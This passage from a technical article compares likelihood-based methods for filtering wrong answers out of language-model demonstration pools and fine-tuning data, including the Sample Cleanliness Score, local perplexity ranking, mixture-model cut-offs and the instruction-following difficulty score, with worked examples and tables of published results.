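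This method doesn't require most of the demonstrations to be correct. Local ranking needs the neighbours' answers to be mostly right, because it uses their scores to estimate what a right answer to a similar question would score. Here the baseline comes from substitute answers, which are meant to be wrong. "Tidal" is a wrong answer to a question about organs whether or not it was right for its original question, so errors in the pool hardly affect the baseline. An example's score also doesn't depend on whether any other example is correct.

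Clean neighbours measure how predictable right answers to similar questions are, whereas substitutes measure how predictable random wrong answers to this question are. The predictability of random wrong answers can be a poor guide to the difficulty that causes the overlap. Suppose the substitutes have an average ratio of 1.0 for both an everyday question and an obscure one. The right answer to the everyday question has a ratio of 0.2, a plausible wrong answer to it has 0.5, and the right answer to the obscure question has 0.7. The scores are 5.0, 2.0 and 1.4, so the plausible wrong answer still scores higher than the right answer to the obscure question. Liang and colleagues warn that their method might discard valid but unusual examples, especially in specialised subjects.

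Using the same substitutes for every question also makes the baseline depend only on the question, so it can't change the order of two answers to the same question. In the earlier example, "tissues" had a loss ratio of 0.19 and "cells" had 0.20, so "tissues" gets the better score whatever the baseline is.

Irrelevant noise, on the other hand, is almost the ideal case for this method, because the pasted-in answers are much like the substitutes from other datasets. A pasted answer therefore has about the same ratio as a typical substitute, and a score near 1. We should expect good results on irrelevant noise, so relevant noise is the more informative test.

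### Results for the Sample Cleanliness Score

On Natural Questions with 40% relevant noise, correcting for difficulty raised the AUROC of the raw answer loss by between 0.12 (Mistral-7B) and 0.22 (GPT-Neo-1.3B). If the raw loss did at least as well as guessing (an AUROC of 0.5), the corrected AUROC was at least 0.62 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. If a gain of this size took the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85, for example, a filter that discards a tenth of the clean examples would catch about 57% of the noisy ones instead of 29%, assuming the scores of clean and noisy examples follow bell curves of equal width.

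To clean a pool, Liang and colleagues use a mixture model to choose a cut-off, then delete every example on the wrong side of it. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama-2-7B with TopK selection and 80% noise, the hardest setting they tried:

| Dataset | Clean pool, no filter | Irrelevant noise, no filter | Irrelevant noise, cleaned | Relevant noise, no filter | Relevant noise, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
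| Natural Questions | 17.40 | 5.33 | 15.40 | 7.33 | 13.80 |
| WebQuestions | 44.11 | 7.09 | 29.29 | 14.48 | 26.30 |
| SciQ | 74.14 | 18.56 | 75.34 | 48.22 | 74.71 |
| SQuAD | 34.47 | 17.63 | 36.37 | 26.03 | 35.83 |

On SciQ, the cleaned pool scored about 75 even though four out of five answers in the original pool were wrong. Deleting the same share of examples at random had little effect by comparison, so the large gains don't come from having a smaller pool.

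The SciQ result implies that the filter detects wrong answers very well. An unfiltered pool with 20% relevant noise scored 71.44, so the cleaned pool, which scored 74.71, probably contained less noise than that. The pool started with four wrong answers for each right one, so to get below 20% noise, the filter would have to keep right answers at more than 16 times the rate of wrong ones. Raw likelihood seems unlikely to come close to that ratio.

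SciQ and SQuAD are favourable cases for two reasons. Their questions come with a passage containing the answer, so the model doesn't have to know it already. The choice of demonstration also matters little, so losing most of the pool does no harm. On a clean SciQ pool, random selection scored 74.83 and TopK 74.14. WebQuestions has no such passages, and the choice of demonstration matters much more, with TopK scoring 44.11 on the clean pool and random selection 22.64. After cleaning, fewer closely matching examples remain, and the score recovers only partly. On Natural Questions with 80% relevant noise, the cleaned pool scored 13.80, about the same as an unfiltered pool with 40% noise.

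The number of substitutes makes little difference, and the scoring model usually doesn't either. The largest gap between scoring models was 2.4 points, on Natural Questions with TopK and 40% relevant noise, where the final score was 14.07 with GPT-Neo-1.3B and 16.47 with Mistral-7B.

The filter's clearest weakness is long answers. On WebQuestions with 40% relevant noise, Liang and colleagues found that 36% of the noisy answers it wrongly kept were longer than 7 tokens, compared with 12% of the noisy answers it caught and 14% of the clean answers it kept. If we assume the filter missed a fifth of all noisy answers, it would have missed about 43% of the long ones and 15% of the others.

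They suggest that longer answers have more complex probability distributions, and that normalising the estimates for length might help. But their losses are already averaged per token, and the likely problem is that averaging dilutes the effect of a single wrong word. Scoring only the words that carry the answer would probably work better, if someone can identify them.

### Opposite results for local ranking

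Liang and colleagues also ran local perplexity ranking as a comparison, and their results contradict those in the original paper by Gao and colleagues. Across the 36 settings with relevant noise that both groups tested, Gao and colleagues found that local ranking always did better than no filter, while Liang and colleagues found that it always did worse. The settings combine four question-answering datasets, three noise levels (20%, 40% and 60%) and three selection methods: random, TopK, and DPP, which favours demonstrations that differ from one another.

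The table compares some of the results, with the score before and after local ranking:

| Setting | Gao et al.'s 2024 experiments | Liang et al.'s 2025 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, random selection, clean pool | 68.15 → 67.93 | 74.83 → 69.43 |
| SciQ, TopK, 60% irrelevant noise | 29.31 → 48.06 | 36.95 → 41.21 |
| SciQ, TopK, 60% relevant noise | 49.47 → 56.32 | 58.45 → 53.28 |
| WebQuestions, TopK, clean pool | 30.16 → 29.24 | 44.11 → 26.49 |
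| WebQuestions, TopK, 60% relevant noise | 18.88 → 21.28 | 21.19 → 14.10 |
| SQuAD, TopK, 40% relevant noise | 49.37 → 53.90 | 31.47 → 25.23 |

In Liang and colleagues' runs, local ranking did worse than no filter on 11 of 12 clean pools, where every answer was right. It did slightly better than no filter in 10 of 12 cases with 80% irrelevant noise, where clean answers were the minority. Their main objection to local ranking, that it fails when clean answers are no longer the majority, can't explain these results.

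The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Gao and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, while Liang and colleagues say only that they used Llama-2-7B. The unfiltered scores differ widely, especially on SQuAD, so the prompts or test questions probably differ too. Liang and colleagues' WebQuestions pool had only 1,261 examples. In a pool that small, a candidate's four nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so replacing the candidate could lose the advantage of TopK. Consistent with this, the clean-pool score fell from 44.11 almost to the level of random selection.

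A small pool can't explain the result on SQuAD, though, where the second group had 20,000 examples. Lost relevance doesn't explain the drop of more than 5 points on SciQ with random selection from a clean pool either. A randomly chosen example has no special relevance to the test question, and its replacement is also correct, so the only systematic change is a preference for predictable text. Gao and colleagues saw a drop of 0.2 points in the same setting, so it seems quite likely that the two groups used different versions of local ranking.

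Liang and colleagues probably also copied one set of scores by mistake. On Natural Questions with relevant noise, their four scores for local ranking with TopK match the four with DPP to two decimal places, whereas the corresponding scores for irrelevant noise all differ, as do the unfiltered scores. The error would affect only a few of the 36 comparisons, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single score.

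Both papers also have errors in their text. Liang and colleagues report a 37.94-point gain on SciQ with 80% irrelevant noise, but their table lists that gain at 60% noise and a larger one, 56.78 points, at 80%. Gao and colleagues report a rise from 28.21 to 42.00 on Natural Questions, but their table lists it under SciQ.

A more serious worry is that Liang and colleagues ran their method with substitutes from the pool and again with substitutes from other datasets, then reported the better result in each case. Someone cleaning a real pool can't choose this way without test questions with known answers. Liang and colleagues also report results with substitutes from other datasets alone, for Natural Questions and SciQ at 40% and 60% noise. All 24 of these scores are within one point of the main results, and some are slightly higher. Picking the better result therefore seems to have made little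 difference, at least on these two datasets.

The Sample Cleanliness Score makes large gains over an unfiltered pool in nearly every noisy setting, so the case for it doesn't depend on who is right about local ranking. But all of those results come from the researchers who proposed the score, and they used injected noise. Liang and colleagues, who have a competing method, in effect gave local ranking an outside test, and it did badly. An independent comparison using both groups' code would be more useful than further argument about which assumptions are more realistic.

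Anyone with a verified sample can test both the Sample Cleanliness Score and local ranking on their own pool. They can compute an AUROC directly from the Sample Cleanliness Score. A rank among five examples has only five possible values, so for local ranking it is better to subtract the neighbours' median answer loss from the candidate's own and measure how well the difference separates clean from noisy examples. If neither method separates them clearly better than the raw loss, differences in difficulty probably aren't the main problem in that pool, or these corrections aren't removing them.

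## Setting a cut-off and checking what it removes

A filter needs a cut-off as well as a score, and the cut-off determines how many clean examples the filter removes along with the noisy ones.

### What an AUROC means for 1,000 examples

Take a pool of 1,000 examples, 200 of them noisy, and discard the 200 with the worst scores. Suppose that clean and noisy scores form bell curves of equal width, and measure them in standard deviations above the clean average, so that higher is worse. An AUROC of 0.67, the figure for the whole pool in the earlier worked comparison, puts the noisy average at 0.63. The cut-off c then has to satisfy

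800 × [1 − Φ(c)] + 200 × [1 − Φ(c − 0.63)] = 200

The first term counts the clean examples above the cut-off, and the second counts the noisy ones. The solution is c = 0.99, which removes 800 × 0.160 = 128 clean examples and 200 × 0.359 = 72 noisy ones. The remaining pool of 800 still contains the other 128 noisy examples, so noise falls only from 20% to 16%.

With an AUROC of 0.92, the noisy average is 2 and the cut-off is 1.45. The filter then discards 800 × 0.073 = 58 clean examples and 200 × 0.708 = 142 noisy ones. Of the 800 examples that remain, 58 are noisy, or about 7%.

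The result also depends on how noisy the pool was to begin with. Each row below discards as many examples as there are noisy ones:

| Noisy examples in 1,000 | AUROC | Noisy examples discarded | Clean examples discarded | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 43 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.92 | 26 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 72 | 128 | 16% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 142 | 58 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.67 | 312 | 188 | 38% |
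| 500 | 0.92 | 421 | 79 | 16% |

In a nearly clean pool, filtering by the weaker score removes six clean examples for every noisy one, and even the better score removes almost as many clean examples as noisy ones.

A strict cut-off can make up for a weak score. With an AUROC of 0.67 and 200 noisy examples out of 1,000, the 100 best-scoring examples include only about 7 noisy ones. But keeping only those 100 discards 707 of the 800 clean examples, which is a serious loss if the selection method relies on finding close matches.

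### Fixed shares and ranks within groups

Discarding a fixed share is simple, but it requires a good guess at the noise level. If only 5% of the answers in a pool are wrong, discarding 20% of the pool using a score with an AUROC of 0.67 removes about nine clean examples for every noisy one. Automatic methods also differ in how much they select. In *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), one method flagged 35% of a corpus of 2,337 examples as possible errors, while another removed between 9% and 14% of every corpus tested.

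Ranking within groups, as Gao and colleagues do with each candidate's neighbours, prevents most of the deletions from coming from hard topics. But it removes about the same share of every group, even if most of the errors are in one of them. Suppose a pool has 500 questions about dates, with 180 wrong answers, and 500 about sports teams, with 20. Discarding the worst 100 in each group would leave 80 wrong answers about dates and remove 80 correct answers about teams, even if the score ranked every wrong answer below every correct one.

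### Letting a mixture model choose

Liang and colleagues set their cut-off by fitting a two-part Gaussian mixture to the Sample Cleanliness Scores. Under this model, every score comes from one of two bell curves, each with its own average, width and share of the pool. Fitting starts with a rough guess at the curves. It then computes the probability that each score came from each curve, uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the curves, and repeats both steps until the curves no longer change.

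The curve with the lower average cleanliness score represents the noisy examples. The probability that an example with score s is noisy is

q = π_noisy × f_noisy(s) / [π_noisy × f_noisy(s) + π_clean × f_clean(s)]

where π is a curve's share of the pool and f(s) is its height at s. Liang and colleagues discard an example if q is above 0.5. In pools with 60% noise, final scores on Natural Questions and SciQ hardly changed when they moved this threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9.

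The procedure isn't fully automatic, because it also uses a second threshold that varies by dataset, from 4.0 for WebQuestions to 12.5 for SQuAD. Its name, "gmm_part_thres", suggests that it restricts which scores go into the mixture. Each dataset's value stays the same at every noise level, but someone with a new pool would still have to choose one.

A mixture helps little when the score separates clean and noisy examples poorly. In the pool with 20% noise, clean examples outnumber noisy ones four to one, so q reaches 0.5 only where a score is four times as likely under the noisy curve. With an AUROC of 0.67, that happens about 2.5 standard deviations above the clean average. Even if the procedure recovered both curves exactly, it would discard only 11 of the 1,000 examples, 6 of them noisy. With an AUROC of 0.92, it would discard 160, 124 of them noisy.

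The procedure may also fit the wrong curves. Two bell curves of equal size and width add up to a single hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC above 0.92. Below that, the histogram has no dip between the two groups, so the fitted curves could easily describe hard and easy questions instead of right and wrong answers.

Skewed scores make this worse. The Sample Cleanliness Score is a ratio that can't fall below zero but can be very large, so its distribution probably has a long tail, which a bell curve fits badly. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) addressed a similar problem, scores piling up at one end of their range, by replacing bell curves with more flexible beta distributions. A simpler remedy to try is taking the logarithm of the cleanliness score before fitting.

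A two-part model also always produces two groups, even if every answer in the pool is right. *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm poor splits do when few labels are wrong. It used K-means, a simpler way of forming two groups, to find misplaced joint markers in photographs of people. Removing the flagged markers before training lowered the model's accuracy from 0.633 to 0.601 when 10% of the markers were wrong, but raised it from 0.544 to 0.618 when 20% were wrong.

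Cardinale and colleagues suggest that K-means suits noisier data better because it tends to form groups of similar size. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain their results. Their F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged markers that were errors, rose from 0.51 at 10% noise to 0.78 at 40%. A detector that always caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 15% of correct markers would produce almost the same scores. At 10% noise, it would remove 80 wrong markers and 135 correct ones from every 1,000.

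A third group can protect borderline cases. In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) fitted mixtures to scores for medical images. Using two groups led them to change many correct labels, but with three they could leave an ambiguous middle group alone and change only the worst one. In a pool of demonstrations, the middle group would be a sensible place to start checking by hand.

### Using a hand-checked sample

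The best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that deleting a clean example costs B on average and keeping a noisy one costs H. Deleting an example that is noisy with probability q is worthwhile when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × B, which means

q > B / (B + H)

If a noisy example does as much harm as a clean one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to one-third. To estimate q, one can count the share of wrong answers in each range of scores in a verified random sample. These estimates are rough. If a range contains 40 verified examples and 36% of them are wrong, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

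*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) provides some evidence that H is large. Bodner tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, using labelled examples similar to each test item. For items with three correct examples, Bodner either deleted some of the examples or gave them wrong labels. The wrong labels lowered scores by 13.1 points more than the deletions did. Deleting a doubtful example may therefore be better than keeping it, but it matters how doubtful examples are identified. Deleting examples whose labels didn't match the model's own predictions didn't help, which is a bad sign for filters that rely on a model's own probabilities.

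Checking by hand helps in proportion to the share of the pool checked. In Bodner's tests, plausible errors in 30% of the pool lowered the main model's score by 7.0 points. Checking a random tenth of the pool recovered 0.7 points, and checking the tenth that the program retrieved most often recovered 1.0, though the difference could be chance.

Even a weak score can make checking more efficient. In the pool of 1,000, a score with an AUROC of 0.67 places 72 errors among the 200 worst-scoring examples, compared with 40 in a random 200. A reviewer who checks those 200 can keep the 128 clean examples and correct the wrong answers instead of deleting them. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a small robot experiment in which average success was 73.8% without a filter, 78.8% after removing flagged demonstrations, and 90.0% after correcting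 their instructions.

### Weighting instead of deleting

Yilmaz, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *TraceICL*, keep every selected demonstration but give doubtful ones less influence. Their system answers questions about images from four demonstrations. A small language model computes the answer loss of each demonstration. The weight of demonstration j is

wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

where zⱼ is the number of standard deviations by which its answer loss falls below the average of the four, and the sum runs over all four. The main model then scores each possible reply. It takes the reply's log-likelihood given the full prompt and adds half the weighted average of its log-likelihoods given one demonstration at a time.

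If the answer losses are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 3.6, the weights are 39%, 32%, 26% and 3%, so the suspicious fourth demonstration has little effect on the added term, though it still influences the reply through the full prompt.

The weights depend only on how the four losses compare with one another. With losses of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.26, the gaps are ten times smaller but the weights are the same. If all four answers are right, the method still gives less weight to the least predictable one.

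Averaged over five tasks, the system scored 59.91 with no weighting or discarding, 60.52 with soft weights, and 59.66 when it discarded demonstrations below a confidence threshold. (The paper reports 60.11 for the first, but the five scores it lists average 59.91.) Yilmaz and colleagues describe discarding as better than no calibration, but it scored lower on all five tasks. The differences are small, but they suggest that discarding demonstrations can lower scores even when soft weighting raises them.

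They also replaced 30% of the answers with answers to other questions in VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The full system's score fell from 52.64 to 50.31, while the score for ordinary prompting fell from 50.28 to 44.62. The swapped answers are irrelevant noise, which is the easier kind to detect. The system also changes how it selects and arranges demonstrations, so weighting may account for only part of the benefit. Weighting also requires extra runs of the model for each question and access to its token probabilities.

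### What a filter costs on a clean pool

Liang and colleagues ran their filter on pools without any injected noise, where all it could do was remove clean examples. The table shows exact-match scores before and after filtering:

| Dataset | Pool size | Random selection | TopK | DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10,000 | 14.00 → 13.40 | 17.40 → 16.33 | 18.33 → 16.93 |
| WebQuestions | 1,261 | 22.64 → 23.41 | 44.11 → 36.33 | 45.12 → 37.04 |
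| SciQ | 6,059 | 74.83 → 75.98 | 74.14 → 74.66 | 74.13 → 74.94 |
| SQuAD | 20,000 | 34.70 → 35.17 | 34.47 → 35.33 | 36.47 → 37.20 |

On WebQuestions, filtering lowered the score by nearly 8 points with TopK but did not lower it with random selection. The remaining examples were evidently no worse on average, but TopK found fewer close matches in such a small pool. On SciQ and SQuAD, where close matches matter little, scores rose slightly.

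The size of the loss suggests that the filter removed many examples. In noisy WebQuestions pools, deleting 40% of examples at random lowered TopK scores by 11% to 18%. The filter lowered the score by 18% on the clean pool, which had no injected errors. If its deletions did about as much damage as random ones, it removed around 40% of that pool, or perhaps more.

With TopK and 20% relevant noise (plausible errors), filtering raised the WebQuestions score only from 36.55 to 36.85 and the Natural Questions score from 15.93 to 16.00. On these two datasets, the benefits and harms of filtering out plausible errors therefore roughly cancel out at about 20% noise. Filtering helped more against irrelevant noise, raising the WebQuestions score from 34.98 to 37.76 at the same noise level.

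Among clean examples, a cut-off is most likely to remove those whose right answers are hard for the model to predict, such as obscure facts and unusual wordings like "Volvo Buses". Specialist fields have many of both. Suppose a tenth of a clean pool covers a specialist field and scores one standard deviation worse on average than the rest. Discarding the worst-scoring 20% of the pool then removes 51% of the specialist examples and 17% of the others.

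The correct examples that a likelihood filter removes may be the ones the model needs most. Bodner found that wrong labels lowered scores by 15.5 points on items where the model was unsure without examples, and by 5.3 points where it was confident. If right labels also have the most influence when the model is unsure, the filter tends to remove the examples the model would learn from and keep those that confirm the answers it would have given anyway.

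### Correct and useful demonstrations

Finding wrong answers and improving results are separate goals. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* calls a demonstration correct if its answer is right for its input, and measures its usefulness by comparing error rates with the rest of the prompt unchanged:

usefulness = error rate without the demonstration − error rate with it

Whether an example is correct depends only on the example, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the questions the model has to answer. A correct example can make the model's answers worse.

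The researchers tested this with 32 demonstrations of judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They rewrote a sentence such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to begin "I can't say", and changed its label from positive to negative, which is correct for the new sentence. But when they changed all 32 demonstrations in similar ways, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%.

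Replacing the sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less damage, so having fewer good examples can't by itself explain the fall. The researchers suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences leads the model to treat reversing the sentiment as part of the task. A perfect detector of wrong answers would still have kept all the negated demonstrations.

The test is artificial because few demonstration pools consist entirely of negated praise. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. The problem is clearest in small models, where the case for filtering is also strongest.

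A robotics study by Bedi (2026), *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found that better detection didn't lead to better results either. Bedi trained a simulated robot arm to move a bowl by imitating demonstrations, but in 64 of the 80 demonstrations the gripper let go too early. When the data was filtered with the detector that had the highest AUROC, 0.804, the arm succeeded 13.3% of the time. With a detector whose AUROC was 0.638, it succeeded 90.0% of the time. Every filter kept 60 demonstrations, and since only 16 were good, at least 44 of the 60 were defective. This was an extreme test of a single fault, and the second detector also used known good demonstrations as a reference, but it shows that the particular errors a filter leaves behind can matter more than how well it ranks demonstrations overall.

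Measuring usefulness directly may work better when there is enough compute. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) gave robots demonstrations in context and found no detectable benefit from removing the worst ones. Choosing the five with the highest measured usefulness, however, raised success by 7 points over using all 20. For a language model, this would mean testing demonstrations on held-out questions, which takes far more computation than scoring the demonstrations' answers.

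### A short audit

After filtering, someone should check random samples of both the removed and the kept examples. In the pool of 1,000 with an AUROC of 0.67, about 36 of 100 removed examples would be wrong (with a margin of error of about 9), compared with 16 of 100 kept ones (about 7). The correct answers among the removed examples are also worth reading. If most are dates or come from one specialist subject, the cut-off is partly selecting by topic.

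The next step is to delete the same number of examples at random, several times, and compare the final scores on the same test questions. *Data filtering methods* made this comparison on its corpus of 2,337 examples, where its two filters beat random removal by 0.135 and 0.059 F1. Small test sets can make this comparison misleading. Bodner estimates that a test with 100 to 200 items ranks two prompt designs correctly 79% to 97% of the time when the gain is large, but only 56% to 64% of the time when they are nearly tied.

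Finally, the filter should be run with the same settings on a pool of verified examples. That pool has no errors to remove, so any drop in the final score comes from losing correct examples. If the drop is large and the first sample from the real pool contained few errors, it is better to leave the real pool unfiltered and use the scores only to decide which answers to check first.

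## Using likelihood to filter training data

A training example changes the model's weights and can affect every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas a demonstration affects only the prompts it appears in. People who choose examples for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a new dataset) often compute the same losses as people who screen demonstrations, but they tend to use them in the opposite way, keeping examples with high losses and dropping those with low losses.

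### Why a high loss can be a reason to keep an example

During fine-tuning, each token of an answer pushes the model to make that token more probable. If the token already has probability p, the push on its raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. The push is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05, which is 19 times as strong. So the low-loss examples that a noise filter keeps are the ones the model learns least from.

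In *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat any answer token with a probability above 95% as noise and leave it out of the training signal. By "noise" they mean a token the model can learn nothing from, which is almost the opposite of a wrong answer. Their method raised accuracy by up to 13.7% over ordinary fine-tuning, but it also removes tokens with low attention scores or low relevance to the task, so the probability rule may account for only part of the gain.

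In training, a wrong answer changes the model as much as a surprising correct one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* measured the damage on SQuAD by swapping some of the training answers for answers to other questions. With 40% of the answers swapped, the F1 score of Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, fell from 68.0 to 49.7. Typing errors in 40% of the inputs did not lower the score (69.6). Llama-2-7B's score fell from 85.7 to 73.9 with 40% of the answers swapped, but to 52.2 with only 30% swapped, so single figures from these runs deserve little weight. Across all three models and all three tasks in the study, however, wrong answers generally did far more damage than untidy inputs.

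Three answers could each have a loss of 3. One correctly names the author of an obscure novel, one names the wrong author, and one is a correct proof that is far too advanced for the model. The loss gives no basis for choosing between them, even though the model should learn the right name, shouldn't learn the wrong one, and will probably learn very little from the proof.

### The instruction-following difficulty score

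Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced the best-known attempt to pick out examples worth learning. Their instruction-following difficulty score, or IFD, is the loss ratio L(y|x)/L(y), the same quantity from which Liang and colleagues later built a noise filter. Here x is an instruction, such as "Write a story about a lighthouse", and y is the response in the dataset. The method has four steps:

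1. Sort the instructions into 100 clusters and take 10 examples from each.
2. Train the model on these 1,000 examples once, so that it has some practice at following instructions.
3. Use this model to compute the score of every example in the dataset.
4. Discard examples with a score above 1, then keep the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of the original dataset.

A score above 1 means the instruction made the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two don't match. Among scores below 1, they take a high score as a sign that the instruction is hard for the model to follow and therefore useful for training.

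They tested this on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses written by an older OpenAI model. A LLaMA-7B model trained on the selected 5% did better than one trained on everything. Human judges compared the two models' responses to 100 instructions and preferred the selected-data model 49 times and the full-data model 26 times, with 25 ties. Choosing the examples with the lowest scores produced the worst models of any method they tried. Choosing those with the highest raw loss also did much worse than using the full dataset.

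In the top 5% of Alpaca by score, the most common request was to write a story, and in the bottom 5% it was to rewrite a sentence. An instruction to rewrite a sentence already contains most of the words in the response, so the ratio is low. Many different stories could follow from the same instruction, so the instruction helps much less in predicting the response. This suggests that the score reflects how far an instruction determines its response at least as much as how difficult the instruction is, and neither is a measure of whether the response is correct.

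Other researchers interpret the same score differently. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high score as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, which would be a reason to drop the example. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026) discard records that score 1 or more and keep the top tenth of 17.85 million translation records as the "hardest-but-learnable". A loose or mistaken translation could score as high as a difficult one. A larger model then writes new translations for the selected records, which may remove some of the mistakes before training.

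*Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples of Verilog (a language for designing computer chips), also discards scores of 1 or more and describes this as a natural boundary that needs no tuning. The boundary is less natural than that suggests, because almost any preceding text, even an unrelated instruction, can lower the loss if L(y) comes from scoring the response with nothing before it. A mismatched pair can therefore easily score slightly below 1, at the very top of the range that the selection keeps.

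*T-SHIRT* (2025) found that small edits that preserve an example's meaning can change its score. It also found that more than 20% of response tokens in existing datasets are uninformative, and that leaving them out changes the scores significantly. A high score sometimes reflects an example's surface features instead of its quality.

### The version that uses perplexity

Many later papers use a different formula under the same name. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, divide perplexities instead of losses:

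PPL(y|x) / PPL(y) = exp(L(y|x) − L(y))

Both versions are below 1 in the same cases, when the instruction helps. But the perplexity version is a transformation of PMI per token, so it can rank the remaining examples quite differently from the loss ratio, as PMI did with "1" and "zygote". PMI favours rare answers, but the highest perplexity ratios correspond to the lowest PMI per token, so keeping those examples tends to favour responses that are already predictable on their own. Anyone comparing published results needs to check which formula the researchers used.

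*Superfiltering* also found that a very small model can score the examples. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, ranked examples from three datasets much as Llama-2-7B did, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80. Agreement was weaker at the top of the rankings, where it matters most. Only 24% to 42% of the examples in one model's top 5% were also in the other's. GPT-2 contains far less factual knowledge than Llama-2-7B, so the overall agreement suggests that the score depends mostly on things other than whether a response is factually right.

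### One wrong answer under two rules

The table shows five training examples with made-up losses. The noise filter discards the two examples with the highest ratios. The difficulty rule discards examples with ratios of 1 or more, then keeps the two with the highest ratios among the rest.

| Instruction | Response | L(y\|x) | L(y) | Ratio | Noise filter | Difficulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
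| Correct the punctuation in a sentence | Right | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.10 | Keep | Drop |
| Name the capital of Australia | Right | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.30 | Keep | Drop |
| Write a story about a lighthouse | Good | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 | Keep | Keep |
| Explain how vaccines work | Describes antibiotics | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.90 | Drop | Keep |
| Translate a greeting into French | A soup recipe | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.10 | Drop | Drop |

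The answer about antibiotics is wrong, but the instruction still makes its medical vocabulary slightly easier to predict, so its ratio is 0.9. A noise filter flags this ratio as suspicious. The difficulty rule ranks the example as the most valuable in the set, which makes half of the selected training data wrong. Both rules keep the lighthouse story and drop the soup recipe, but they give different results for every other example.

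The effect on a whole dataset depends on how well the ratio separates right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier pool of 1,000 examples with 200 wrong answers and bell-curve scores, if a ratio of 1 lies two standard deviations above the average for right answers and the AUROC is 0.67, the difficulty rule discards the 35 examples with ratios of 1 or more. It keeps the 100 examples with the next-highest ratios, of which about 36 are wrong, compared with 20 in a random 100.

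A score that detects errors better makes this problem worse. With an AUROC of 0.92, the boundary at 1 catches half of the wrong answers, but about 48 of the 100 selected examples are still wrong. The rule is much safer when the dataset has few errors. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.67, about 10% of the selected examples are wrong.

These figures come from assumed curves, not real data. Counting the wrong answers before and after selection would show directly whether selection keeps errors, but Li and colleagues and the researchers who have since tested the score compare the trained models instead, so the evidence is indirect.

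### Results from models trained on difficult examples

The score works well for selecting training data when another model judges general-purpose responses. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, used it to select 10% of two datasets and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the selected data. For all four combinations of model and dataset, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the model trained on the selected data to the one trained on the full dataset, with wins exceeding losses by 19% to 29% of the test instructions.

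Results on tests with checkable answers are more mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, selecting from Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses GPT-4 wrote, raised both models' scores, while selecting from WizardLM lowered them. In Li and colleagues' original experiment, training on the selected 5% of Alpaca raised the average over four benchmarks from 50.2 to 52.1 but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 41.7 to 36.5. Selecting from WizardLM also lowered the MMLU score, though it raised the score slightly for the larger Llama-2-13B.

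Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*. They fine-tuned Marin-8B, an open model, on between 1,000 and 8,000 examples from pools of 80,000 in mathematics, code and science. Selecting by difficulty score did worse than random selection in 11 of 12 combinations of subject and training size. With 8,000 examples, it raised average accuracy by 3.0 points over the untrained model, while random selection raised it by 4.6. For code, the model trained on difficult examples scored 28.7%, down from 30.5% before fine-tuning.

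Wang and colleagues were testing a competing method of their own, so their results call for some caution. Still, the contrast makes sense. A judge comparing two essays may reward detail and fluency, which training on stories and explanations should improve. Arithmetic and code tests are scored only on correctness, so errors among the difficult examples matter more. Selecting for a high ratio may also pick out correct but badly written solutions, so the poor results don't prove that the selected examples contained more errors.

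Difficult training examples aren't especially good demonstrations. Han and Huang measured how much each example, used as a single demonstration, reduced the difficulty score of related examples. The best tenth by this measure overlapped with the most difficult tenth by 10.1% for Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% for WizardLM, when chance would give 10%. Across all examples, the two rankings had positive correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relationship as negative. There is therefore little reason to use a selection rule designed for training to screen demonstrations.

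### A benchmark for cleaning preference data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Each example in such data has a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response someone preferred. Usually an error is a label that favours the worse response, but the prompt or both responses can also be poor.

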